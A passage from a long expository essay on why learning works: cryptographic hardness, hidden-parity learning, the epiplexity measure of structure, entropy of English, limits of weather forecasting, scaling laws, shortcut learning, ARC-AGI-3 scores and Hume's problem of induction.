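shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c, where u is a truly random string of n bits. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to a statement about prediction, namely that no efficient algorithm can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. "Every efficient algorithm" includes every neural network that anyone could train, so a different inductive bias would not help.

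Secure generators exist only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question, a famous open problem in computer science. The definition of a secure generator describes what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't apply to a particular cipher with a 256-bit key. People trust such ciphers because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

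### Finding a hidden parity

Parity shows that the same data can be easy for one algorithm and hopeless for another. Suppose each example is a string of 30 bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. There are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible subsets, so specifying the rule takes only 30 bits.

Algebra finds the subset quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation,

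s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₃₀x₃₀ = y,

in which only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, for example, the string 010 with label 0 means that s₂ = 0. The string 110 with label 1 means that s₁ + s₂ = 1, so s₁ = 1, and 011 with label 1 gives s₃ = 1 in the same way. For 30 bits, school algebra solves the equations as soon as 30 of them are independent, and 40 random examples are enough 99.9 per cent of the time.

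The usual way to train neural networks, by small steps that each reduce the error, works badly for parity because a nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one. A guess that includes 14 of the right 15 bits agrees with the true label on exactly half of all inputs, and so does a guess that includes none of them. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that training pushes a network in almost the same direction whichever subset of bits is correct. For 30 bits, the typical difference is about one part in 33,000, which random variation between examples hides unless there are around a billion examples. In their experiments, networks learned parities of shorter strings but made no visible progress at 30 bits.

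A parity is easier to learn when it depends on fewer bits. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks can learn parities of two to four bits hidden among 30, although the training time rises steeply with each extra bit. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, compared with 155 million ways to choose 15.

Algebra works partly because the learner can store the equations, which takes about 900 bits for 30 equations with 30 unknowns. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of unknowns needs exponentially many random examples. Unlike the results about ciphers, this one requires no unproved assumption.

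Algebra also fails when some labels are wrong. Solving the equations involves adding them together, and each addition makes errors more likely. If one label in ten is wrong, the sum of two labels is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong about 45 per cent of the time, which is almost as often as a random guess. With 30 bits, a computer can get round this by repeatedly picking 30 examples at random, solving their equations, and checking the answer against other examples. Each pick has a 4 per cent chance of containing only correct labels. The computer could also try all of the roughly one billion subsets of the bits.

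With 1,000 bits, the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵. A few thousand noisy examples still contain enough information to identify the subset, but every known method of doing so is impractical. The best general method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. Cryptographers are confident enough that the problem is hard to have designed encryption schemes that depend on it.

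### Why small pieces are not enough

Ciphers also limit what compositional sparsity can explain. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a combination of functions that each have few inputs. A pseudorandom function computes an output from a secret key and an input. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but someone without the key can't tell it from a function that assigns every output by coin toss, even after choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to build these functions from pseudorandom generators.

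Danhofer and colleagues prove that efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse. Pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable, so they are compositionally sparse, and a deep network of moderate size can represent one exactly. But no efficient learner can find that network from examples, because a learner that predicted new outputs better than chance would distinguish the function from a random one, which no efficient algorithm can do. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot by itself explain why networks learn anything.

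Learnable functions need something more, and Danhofer and colleagues give staircase functions as an example. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. A small staircase is

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

A learner can notice that f tends to be higher when x₁ is +1. It can then look for a bit that matters in combination with x₁, which leads to x₂ and then to x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone can't be learned this way, because no single bit or pair of bits is evidence about the result. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that a suitable deep network trained one layer at a time learns staircases efficiently. Networks needed similar clues from small parts of the input to learn the Random Hierarchy Model.

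### Structure for an observer with limited time

If learnability depends on the observer, a useful measure of the world's order should too. Finzi and colleagues propose one called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data X, and produce samples, within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

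The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program P*, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Roughly, epiplexity measures the patterns the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

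A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because their best description is a tiny program that gives every string the same probability. Their time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. A million alternating bits have little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator, like a series of coin flips, has time-bounded entropy within a few bits of its full length and epiplexity close to a small constant. The proof turns any good model of the output into a test for telling it apart from random strings. Because probabilities add up to 1, a model can compress at most one in 1,024 of all strings by ten bits or more. If it compressed the generator's output by that amount much more often, the test would work, and the generator would not be secure.

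Only an observer with the key or an infeasible amount of computing power could tell a pseudorandom world from a patternless one.

It is harder to prove that anything has a lot of epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but the proof doesn't identify any examples. The logarithm grows very slowly (for a terabyte of data it is about 43), so Finzi and colleagues describe this as a very modest amount of structure, far below their estimates for real data.

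### Reading structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much they have learned. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next token, and it falls as the network learns. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

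Here Zᵢ is the training token at step i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the final network.

Suppose a network trains on a million tokens. Its loss is 5 bits per token for the first 100,000, 3 bits for the next 100,000 and 2 bits from then on. The area between the loss curve and its final level is 100,000 × 3 + 100,000 × 1 = 400,000 bits. Encoding a million new tokens would take about 2 million bits, which is the estimate of their time-bounded entropy. On pure noise the loss would never fall, and on a trivial pattern it would fall almost at once, so the area would be small in both cases. The researchers repeat this for networks of different sizes and training lengths, and use the one that gives the shortest total description within the computing budget.

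The estimate is based on a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token using the network's current predictions, and both then train on it. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed for the data alone from the total sent leaves the bits needed for the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same calculation and concludes that a simple model is one that can be learned from few samples.

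However, every bit the sender transmits encodes a token, and none specifically describes the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, therefore describe this reasoning as heuristic. They prove that the area, averaged over possible training sets, is at least as large as one measure of the trained network's description length, but only if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Language models normally fit their data far less closely, because their loss on text stays well above zero. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the short program it implies isn't guaranteed to run within the time limit.

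Their stricter method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network. The number of bits the sender needs depends only on how much the two networks' predictions differ, and the result is an explicit description of the student with a known running time. This method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Requential Coding* (2026), which introduces the method, notes that the estimate also includes information the network learns and later forgets.

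### Short rules with different amounts of structure

Elementary cellular automata are a good test because their rules are all equally short. An automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify any of the 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first. In the table, "exclusive or" means that exactly one of the two values is 1.

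| Rule | New state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Opposite of the left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left, exclusive or (centre or right) | Highest possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Centre, exclusive or (left or right) | Medium | High |

Rule 15 shifts the row and flips its bits, and the networks learned it quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, and on rule 54 their loss kept falling slowly as they trained for longer. Under all three rules the first row determines the last, so the Shannon entropy of the last row given the first is zero. Rules 30 and 54 also have the same formula with two cells swapped. So knowing that a law is short and deterministic isn't enough to tell whether a learner can use it.

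The order in which a learner meets the data also matters. Shannon entropy is the same whether we learn X and then Y or Y and then X, but this symmetry fails for observers with limited time. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on eight steps of rule 30 in both directions. Predicting the later row from the earlier one, the networks became as accurate as possible, whereas in the reverse direction a gap remained. (Eight steps forwards were evidently manageable, though 48 were not.)

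A similar effect appeared in experiments with records of chess games. One set of networks was trained on the moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves only requires following the rules. Working out the moves from the position is harder, because a network has to infer how the game might have got there. The second order produced higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except when the networks were so small or briefly trained that they learned only superficial patterns.

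### Learning more than the rule contains

A learner with limited time can need a description of the world that is longer than the law that generates the world. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell on the grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A table with 18 entries covers every case.

On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, predicting 1,000 steps ahead by applying the rule takes a billion cell updates. An observer without enough computing power for that can look for familiar objects instead. A block of four cells stays where it is. A glider, which is a pattern of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 1,000 steps it will be 250 cells away along the diagonal unless it hits something. To predict well this way, the observer needs a catalogue of objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions.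 The catalogue is much longer than the rule, and more of it becomes useful on bigger boards.

An observer with enough time would need only the rule and the starting grid, not the catalogue. The gliders are real patterns in the grid, but only the slower observer has to know about them. Concepts may therefore reflect the limits of minds as well as the clusters and purposes that Quine and Dupré discussed.

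Finzi and colleagues observed this effect with rule 54, though they have not proved that the Game of Life works this way. They trained some networks to predict a row 64 steps ahead directly, and others to write out every fourth row on the way, which takes more computation but makes each prediction simpler. With small computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Presumably these networks had learned the rule itself and no longer needed a catalogue of its effects.

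A learner may also need extra structure because it has less information than the process that produced the data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective story that names the murderer near the end. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues imitated this by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the networks. With h cells hidden, the networks reached the best possible loss of h bits, but the computation required grew exponentially with h. Epiplexity also rose, although the process that generated the data had hardly changed.

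Chess is a larger example. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but that would take far too long. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead trained a network with tens of millions of parameters by playing against itself. Anyone could recreate such a network from the rules and the training program, so by the usual measures it contains hardly any information beyond them, but epiplexity explains why it is still useful.

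### Text, images and new tasks

Finzi and colleagues compared natural data by training networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using the same amount of computation for each. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random to the networks, because it concerned the exact shades of individual pixels.

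They then extrapolated to larger datasets with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. If the loss of a network with N parameters and D training tokens is

E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β,

where the other symbols are constants for each kind of data, then the epiplexity of a dataset of 𝒟 tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β)

as computing power grows. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels, after converting to bits. This is about 3 per cent of the total information in the text and 0.15 per cent of the information in the images. The figures depend on how the data are presented, however. Replacing pixels with codes for larger visual features nearly triples the figure for a trillion image tokens.

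Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why training on text prepares networks for so many other tasks. A network that has learned more structure has more to reuse on data from a different source, an ability called out-of-distribution generalisation. They tested this with the two sets of chess networks. After further training on 50,000 examples, both sets solved difficult puzzles equally well, but the networks that had learned from the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task less like the original one.

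A larger area above the final loss can be a bad sign. On two collections of photographs, Yang and colleagues found that this area had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. In their setting, the area measures how much a network had to absorb to fit one task, and absorbing more made the network less reliable on new cases from the same source. Any benefit of epiplexity must therefore come from structure that other tasks share. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its relevance, so high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on a particular task.

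There is still little evidence that epiplexity predicts performance on new tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the Pile, a large collection of text, in which a method called ADO chose training data whose loss was falling quickly. The selected data had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it did better on other tasks. But Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that the Pile is a poor test of such methods. A small model trained only on the Pile's largest section, a set of ordinary web pages, outperformed one trained on the data that ADO selected.

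Su and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested". They trained a separate model on each of the Pile's five largest sections and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five points, this is borderline significant (p = 0.05). They also tested a method that selects data for epiplexity on a more balanced collection. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 42.2 per cent without selection, 42.8 per cent with ADO and 43.3 per cent with the new method. For models a tenth of that size, the new method was only 0.1 points ahead of ADO, which is within the variation between training runs.

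### Rewording the second step

Step 2 of the argument, that our world has regularities of a particular kind, is too weak. If "a particular kind" means having a short description or dividing into small pieces, a world run by a cipher would satisfy it, yet no brain or computer could learn anything there. The step should be that *our world has regularities that a learner with the time, memory and data of a brain or a computer can find and use*.

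This version does not require a short description of everything. Finzi and colleagues note that a simulation of basic physics might be a far shorter program for describing natural data than any language model, but that nobody could run it. A child who learns to recognise dogs uses regularities that take much longer to state than the laws of physics but much less computation to apply.

The new wording also makes step 2 partly a claim about learners. To avoid circular reasoning, an experimenter has to fix the learner's resources in advance and measure the structure separately from the learner's success. Epiplexity makes this possible in principle, because its definition considers every program that runs within the time limit. In practice, the estimates come from transformers trained in the standard way, so they may partly measure how well the data suit transformers. Finzi and colleagues list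 the fixed architecture among their sources of error but doubt that it would change the ranking of datasets whose estimates are far apart. Repeating the measurements with very different kinds of learner would test this.

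## How far can a learner generalise beyond its data?

If learners succeed by finding and using regularities in the world, their success should be limited in three ways. More data will not help them predict any part of an outcome that follows no regularity. If the regularities involve many independent variables, more data should help only slowly. And a regularity that holds where the learner trained may not hold elsewhere.

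### How much of English is unpredictable?

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated how uncertain a reader is about the next letter of a text given the letters before it. If all 26 letters were equally common and unrelated, each would carry 4.70 bits. The figure falls to 4.14 bits after accounting for the frequency of each letter, to 3.56 with the frequencies of letter pairs, and to about 3.3 with those of three-letter groups. Shannon had no tables for longer groups, so he relied on people, who know many of their language's patterns without calculating them.

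Shannon had a volunteer guess each letter of a passage in turn until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times. Shannon replaced each letter with the number of guesses it took. An identical twin of the volunteer, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn these numbers back into the text. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, but they take few bits to write down because most of them are 1. The number of bits needed per letter gives an upper limit on the entropy, and a related argument gives a lower limit. For a reader who knew the 100 preceding letters, the limits were about 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

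Shannon's figures seemed to level off at around 100 letters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the game with four language models and up to about 10,000 characters of context. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the number of bits needed for the next character kept falling slowly over the whole range. Only poems seemed to reach a plateau. In response to Shannon's data, Hilberg had proposed that uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/√n for n characters of context, and so approaches zero. By that formula, going from 100 characters to 10,000 would cut uncertainty to a tenth. The measured fall was much slower, but it does not rule out a limit of zero.

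Scaling laws also give an estimate of the floor. In the formula E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β, the constant E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters (N) and data (D). In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it at about 2.4 bits per token for their text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published formula did not fit data they had reconstructed from the original graphs, and their new fit put E at about 2.6 bits. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded its results too much. Its margins of error were also too narrow. Margins that small would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

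At four or five characters per token, both values come to between 0.5 and 0.7 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower limit. But no one has trained a model with unlimited data, so E is always an extrapolation. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard method, which searches from 4,500 starting points for the best combination of five numbers, including E. A slightly lower E can fit nearly as well if the curve approaches it slightly more slowly.

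The floor also depends on more than the language. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) estimates a separate irreducible error for each pairing of training data and test data. Scaling studies usually keep the length of context fixed as well, and Scheibner and colleagues' results suggest that a longer context would lower the floor. E is therefore better understood as the limit for one type of model on one type of text than as the amount of randomness in English. (Some of what remains may be random only to a learner with limited computing power, like the output of a cipher.)

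### The weather two weeks ahead

Chaos can make a system unpredictable even if it follows exact laws. A small error in measuring its present state grows until the forecast is no better than a long-term average. If the error starts at size e, doubles every τ days and makes the forecast useless at size A, the forecast lasts for

T = τ log₂(A/e)

days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the traditional two-week limit on weather forecasts to work by Jule Charney and colleagues in 1966, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. If the initial error is an eighth of the useless level, it takes three doublings, or 15 days, to get there. Halving the initial error adds only five more days.

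By this formula, forecasts could still reach as far ahead as anyone liked if measurements were accurate enough. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this isn't true of the atmosphere, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in a single gust of wind doubles much sooner than an error in the position of a storm. Suppose the first halving of the initial error adds 5 days to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as many days as the one before. The gains are then 5 days, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which never add up to more than 10. This limit, which holds however good the instruments are, is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

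Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network. They started from the recorded state of the atmosphere, ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. They also optimised 61 forecasts over a 32-day window, and these remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

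Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the results as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should work for a month.

However, a model can fit past data well even when the data are unpredictable, as when networks memorised random labels. Vonich and Hakim had much less freedom to fit their data than those networks, because they could adjust only one number for every 64 in the longest forecasts. But weather changes little in six hours, so the numbers in a forecast are far from independent.

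Forecasts optimised over only 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem, because the optimised forecasts were still close to the actual weather on day 14, and an ordinary forecast started that day would also be useful for some time afterwards.

Vonich and Hakim checked this more directly by trying the adjusted starting states in Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes.

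Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast instead. Adjusting a set of numbers about 0.25 per cent the size of the network's parameter count also cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. Adjusting only 1,536 numbers cut it by 71 per cent. Chaos may help to explain this, because small changes early in a forecast can change it greatly later.

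In another experiment, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. This is better evidence of real errors in the recorded weather, although the two networks may share some faults. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain of their earlier conclusion that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

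GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for testing the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that none of the AI weather models they tested on standard data reproduces it. In these models, tiny errors grow at the same rate as larger ones. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes, and they tested the explanation on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short time steps showed rapid error growth, as the simplified atmosphere itself does. Networks trained on only the slow variables at longer steps did not, and their forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

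Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. Its version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its version with one-hour steps did so for only 2 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, so missing detail may not account for the whole difference. A learner can apparently predict large-scale weather better by learning the average effect of small processes than by following each one. But a forecast from a model without the butterfly effect can't establish that the atmosphere lacks it. Two weeks remains a reasonable estimate of the practical limit on forecasts, and the limit set by the atmosphere itself is uncertain.

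The limit applies to the weather on particular days, not to averages. Anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January. But AI weather models do not always reproduce even this kind of regularity. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year. The models' failures included drifting away from a realistic climate and losing the seasons.

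### Why progress slows down

Before neural networks, one way to forecast from data was to find a past day with nearly the same weather and see what happened next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models can forecast with about 40 years, partly because they learn rules for how weather changes instead of looking for a close match.

The estimate is so large because a match must be close in many respects at once. Ten points cover a line at intervals of a tenth of its length. A square needs 100 points for the same spacing, a cube needs 1,000, and a d-dimensional space needs 10^d. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 2^d, which is about 1,000 in ten dimensions and a trillion in forty.

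How far a learner can generalise depends on the intrinsic dimension of its data, which is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space with a million dimensions. But a set of photographs of the same cup on a turntable has an intrinsic dimension of 2 if only the cup's angle and the brightness of the lamp change.

In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan used this idea to explain how a network's error falls as it grows. In their account, a network with N parameters divides the data into about N small regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). Within each region, it approximates the true function with a flat or sloping piece. For a smooth function, the error of a sloping piece is proportional to the square of the region's width. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, and therefore to

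N^(−4/d).

Halving the loss then takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions. That is about 6 times as many for 10 dimensions and about 1,000 for 40.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could control the dimension. The relation is still a plausible account of learning smooth functions, but it is not an accepted explanation of language models. One difficulty is that the implied dimension depends on how researchers fit the loss. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted language models without an irreducible term and found an exponent of 0.076, which would imply about 53 dimensions. Hoffmann and colleagues included the term and found an exponent of 0.34, which would imply about 12.

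Factors other than intrinsic dimension also matter. Favero shows that a convolutional network can avoid the worst effects of high dimension if the function it must learn depends only on small patches of the input. The patch size, rather than the image size, then limits the rate of learning. The Random Hierarchy Model is another exception, since its strings need not lie near a low-dimensional surface.

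Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the rate of improvement from measurements of text. Their theory concerns the amount of training data. It has three steps:

1. Words that are n tokens apart have a correlation that shrinks roughly as n^(−β). In a text of P tokens, random variation has a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
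2. The more context a model can use, the less uncertain it is about the next token. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty above the eventual floor is proportional to n^(−γ).
3. Putting the detectable distance into the second formula shows that the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Halving the loss above the floor would therefore take about 42 times as much text for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia. Networks of two designs improved at close to the predicted rate on the stories, as did GPT-2-style networks on Wikipedia.

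The researchers did not adjust the exponent to match how fast the networks improved, so this supports the claim that the world's structure determines the speed of learning more strongly than a curve fitted to the losses afterwards would. They did use trained networks to estimate γ, but different designs gave similar values. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context in which it can detect correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this, so the exponent depends on the learner as well as the text. The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, far less than the largest language models can handle.

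A steady rate of improvement is not by itself evidence of a particular structure in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines the popular suggestion that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues report that, in the paper's experiments on random walks over networks of points, the loss followed a power law even when the data had no obvious power laws.

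### Habits that fail on the Moon

Floors and rates of improvement describe learners whose new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Yudkowsky's Moon example, in MIRI's reply to Chollet, is about people who succeed somewhere new. But not everything a person has learned on Earth holds on the Moon. In 1971, the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather there, and they landed together. Someone who had learned about gravity and air resistance would have predicted this, but someone who had learned only that feathers fall slowly would have expected the hammer to land first.

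Both people would make the same predictions about feathers on Earth outside a vacuum chamber, so more data of that kind would not reveal which of them had learned a rule that also holds in other conditions. The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation do not cover those conditions, because they assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution shift is a change in that distribution, and a shortcut is a feature that predicts well in training but fails after such a shift.

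In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from another. A network could therefore do well by identifying which system an X-ray came from, and the researchers found that networks could do this almost perfectly. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the system that supplied their training data.

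The usual preference for simplicity can make the problem worse. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. In training, a zero always appeared with one type of vehicle and a one with another, so either half of the picture was enough to determine the label. A bias towards simple rules helped the networks fit this data, but it led them to rely on the digits, which are simpler, and ignore the vehicles. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the vehicle still indicated the right label.

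Changing the data can change which feature a network uses. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who saw a picture with the shape of one object and the texture of another nearly always named the shape. A standard image network chose the shape 22 per cent of the time. After training on pictures with altered textures, the same type of network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. Texture no longer reliably indicated the object in those pictures, so the network had to use other features.

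A network that relies on a shortcut can still have learned a better feature. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues studied networks that identified birds partly from the background. When they retrained only the last layer, using pictures in which the background was no longer a reliable clue, accuracy on birds in unusual places improved greatly, because the earlier layers had already learned features of the birds themselves.

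Weather models show both success and failure at generalising beyond their data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data. The network could not extrapolate from weaker storms to the strongest ones. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the network could use what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere, because the same physics applied in both places.

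### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of simple games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels add new complications. People can solve all the games, which avoid language and specialist knowledge and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, number and space.

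A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so finishing a game by trying almost everything earns little credit. This rewards learning the rules from a few observations, as a person would. A system that scores 50 per cent has therefore not necessarily solved half the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 reports *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games. The best verified score at the benchmark's release was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's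 own methods for managing the information available to the model during a long game.

The rise on the standard harness is good evidence that AI systems can work out unfamiliar rules from experience, which hardly any could do on this test six months earlier. The gap between the scores on the two harnesses is harder to interpret. Astra may already have been able to work out most of the rules but lost track of what it had learned. In that case, the standard score understates how well the model can generalise, while the higher score measures the model and its memory system together. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, but ARC Prize does not claim Astra has general intelligence.

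The scores also come from different models, so the rise does not show one learner adapting to something new. After the release, developers knew the format and could have trained later models on similar games. The games used for the verified scores were not public, but they came from the same designers as the published examples. Success on them is therefore evidence that a model can generalise to new games of this type, but weaker evidence that it can generalise to environments designed by others.

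Even the most unfamiliar of these games has a lot in common with ordinary experience. An action that moves an object now will usually do the same a moment later, and objects do not change for no reason. As on the Moon, the local patterns are new but much of the underlying order is the same. A harder test could change some of that order too, for example by making an action's effect depend on what the player did 50 moves earlier. People might then do badly as well, and human performance would no longer be a useful standard.

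## Does the explanation justify induction or assume it?

A player who sees an action move an object in one of these games expects the action to do the same next time. That expectation rests on past evidence, and so does our belief that the world is orderly. Anyone who cites that order as a reason to trust predictions is therefore assuming that it will last. The low-entropy explanation can account for why prediction has worked so far, but it can't show that prediction will keep working. The main attempts to solve this problem either assume something about the future or leave the problem unsolved.

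### Hume's circle

In his *Enquiry* of 1748, Hume asks what reason anyone has to expect the future to resemble the past. Logic alone supplies none, because the idea that the sun will not rise tomorrow contains no contradiction. Hume imagines Adam, with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience, looking at water for the first time. Adam could not infer from its transparency that it could drown him. The only other source is experience, but every argument from experience already relies on the future resembling the past. Hume complains that such an argument is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question" (quoted by the philosopher of science John Norton in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*).

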